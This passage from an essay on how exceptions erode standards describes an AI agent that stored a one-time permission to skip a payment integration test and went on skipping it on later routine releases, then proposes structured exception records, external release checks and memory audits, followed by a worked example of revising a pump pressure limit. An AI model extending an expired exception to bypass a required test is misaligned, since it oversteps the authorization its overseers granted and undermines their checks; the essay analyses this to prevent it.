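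Barkett and colleagues also suggest anonymous, no-fault incident reports, modeled on a US aviation system. These might let developers learn from each other's near misses before they become public, if the developer that had the near miss recognizes it in time.

### Giving agents a better memory of their exceptions

The agent that kept skipping its payment test had stored the permission without the circumstances. A more useful record of that night would look like this:

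| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Original rule | Run the integration test before any payment release |
| Exception | Release one fix without the test |
| Condition | Payments down and test server unavailable |
| Authorized by | The engineer on call, for this fix only |
| Expires | When payments resume |
| Follow-up | Run the missed test and record the result |

An agent that read this two weeks later would have no basis for skipping the test on a routine change. The fields help only if summarizing preserves them, so the software should copy them unchanged instead of having a model rewrite them. Putting the check outside the agent would be safer still. If the release tool blocks untested code unless it finds a current exception, a bad summary can't get the code released even if it misleads the agent.

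The agent should also reread the original rule, from a file it can't edit, before it acts. Shao and colleagues told a coding agent that its memories were just for reference, but this general reminder helped only somewhat. A reminder of the specific rule might work better, but they did not test that.

The evidence for checking what goes into memory is stronger. In a study by Xiong and colleagues, agents did best when they stored only work checked against a known answer. Stored rules usually made agents less successful in experiments by Wang and colleagues, which is a reason to keep the original records and be suspicious of any summary.

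These experiments mostly concerned task mistakes, and the same checks could miss a bad exception. The untested payment release worked, so a filter that keeps successful work would have kept it. Someone auditing the agent's memory has to check whether the agent had permission as well as whether it succeeded. A monthly audit could delete expired exceptions, trace any rules a model derived from them, and rerun a few tasks with and without the suspect entries. None of the three studies tested whether recording who authorized an exception, and under what condition, stops an agent from extending it.

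### How to change a standard openly

All of these remedies make standards harder to change, and some standards are bad. If limits can never change, people will keep following rules that no longer protect anyone. They may also learn to ignore rules in general, as airline pilots seem to have done with unstable approaches. Crippen and colleagues sensibly recommend that when a project doesn't meet a requirement, managers formally choose whether to change the requirement, waive it or make the project comply.

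Changing it should take more work than granting another exception, and it could go like this:

1. Stop granting new exceptions of this kind until the review is over.
2. Find out why the original limit exists.
3. Write down which results would justify a new limit and which would rule it out.
4. Run the tests, including some under worse conditions than anyone expects in normal use.
5. Let someone who doesn't need the extra output decide, and answer objections in writing.
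6. Publish the new limit with its reasons, the conditions it covers and the result that would cancel it. End all the old exceptions.

Suppose the plant has let crews run pumps at 110 on 30 occasions without a leak, and its managers now want a permanent limit of 120. The clean record is weak evidence that 120 is safe, because a leak rate of almost one run in ten could still produce it, and none of the runs reached 120.

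An engineer finds that the limit of 100 came from tests in which the weakest seal burst at 150, which the designers divided by 1.5 to leave a margin. Most of the pumps now have stronger seals. Before testing these, the plant agrees to keep the same margin, so every seal it tests must hold to at least 180. It tests 12 at the highest temperature the pumps ever reach, and the weakest bursts at 186.

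The chief engineer, who has no production target, approves a limit of 120 for the 31 pumps with new seals. The limit for the other nine stays at 100, and any crew that has been running one of them at 110 has to turn it down. If a seal from a later batch bursts below 180, the limit for every pump returns to 100 until someone finds out why it burst.

A month later, a crew asks to run at 130. Under the old system, its manager could have said this was only 8 percent above what the plant already allowed. Now the reviewer multiplies 130 by 1.5, gets 195, and refuses because one of the seals burst at 186.
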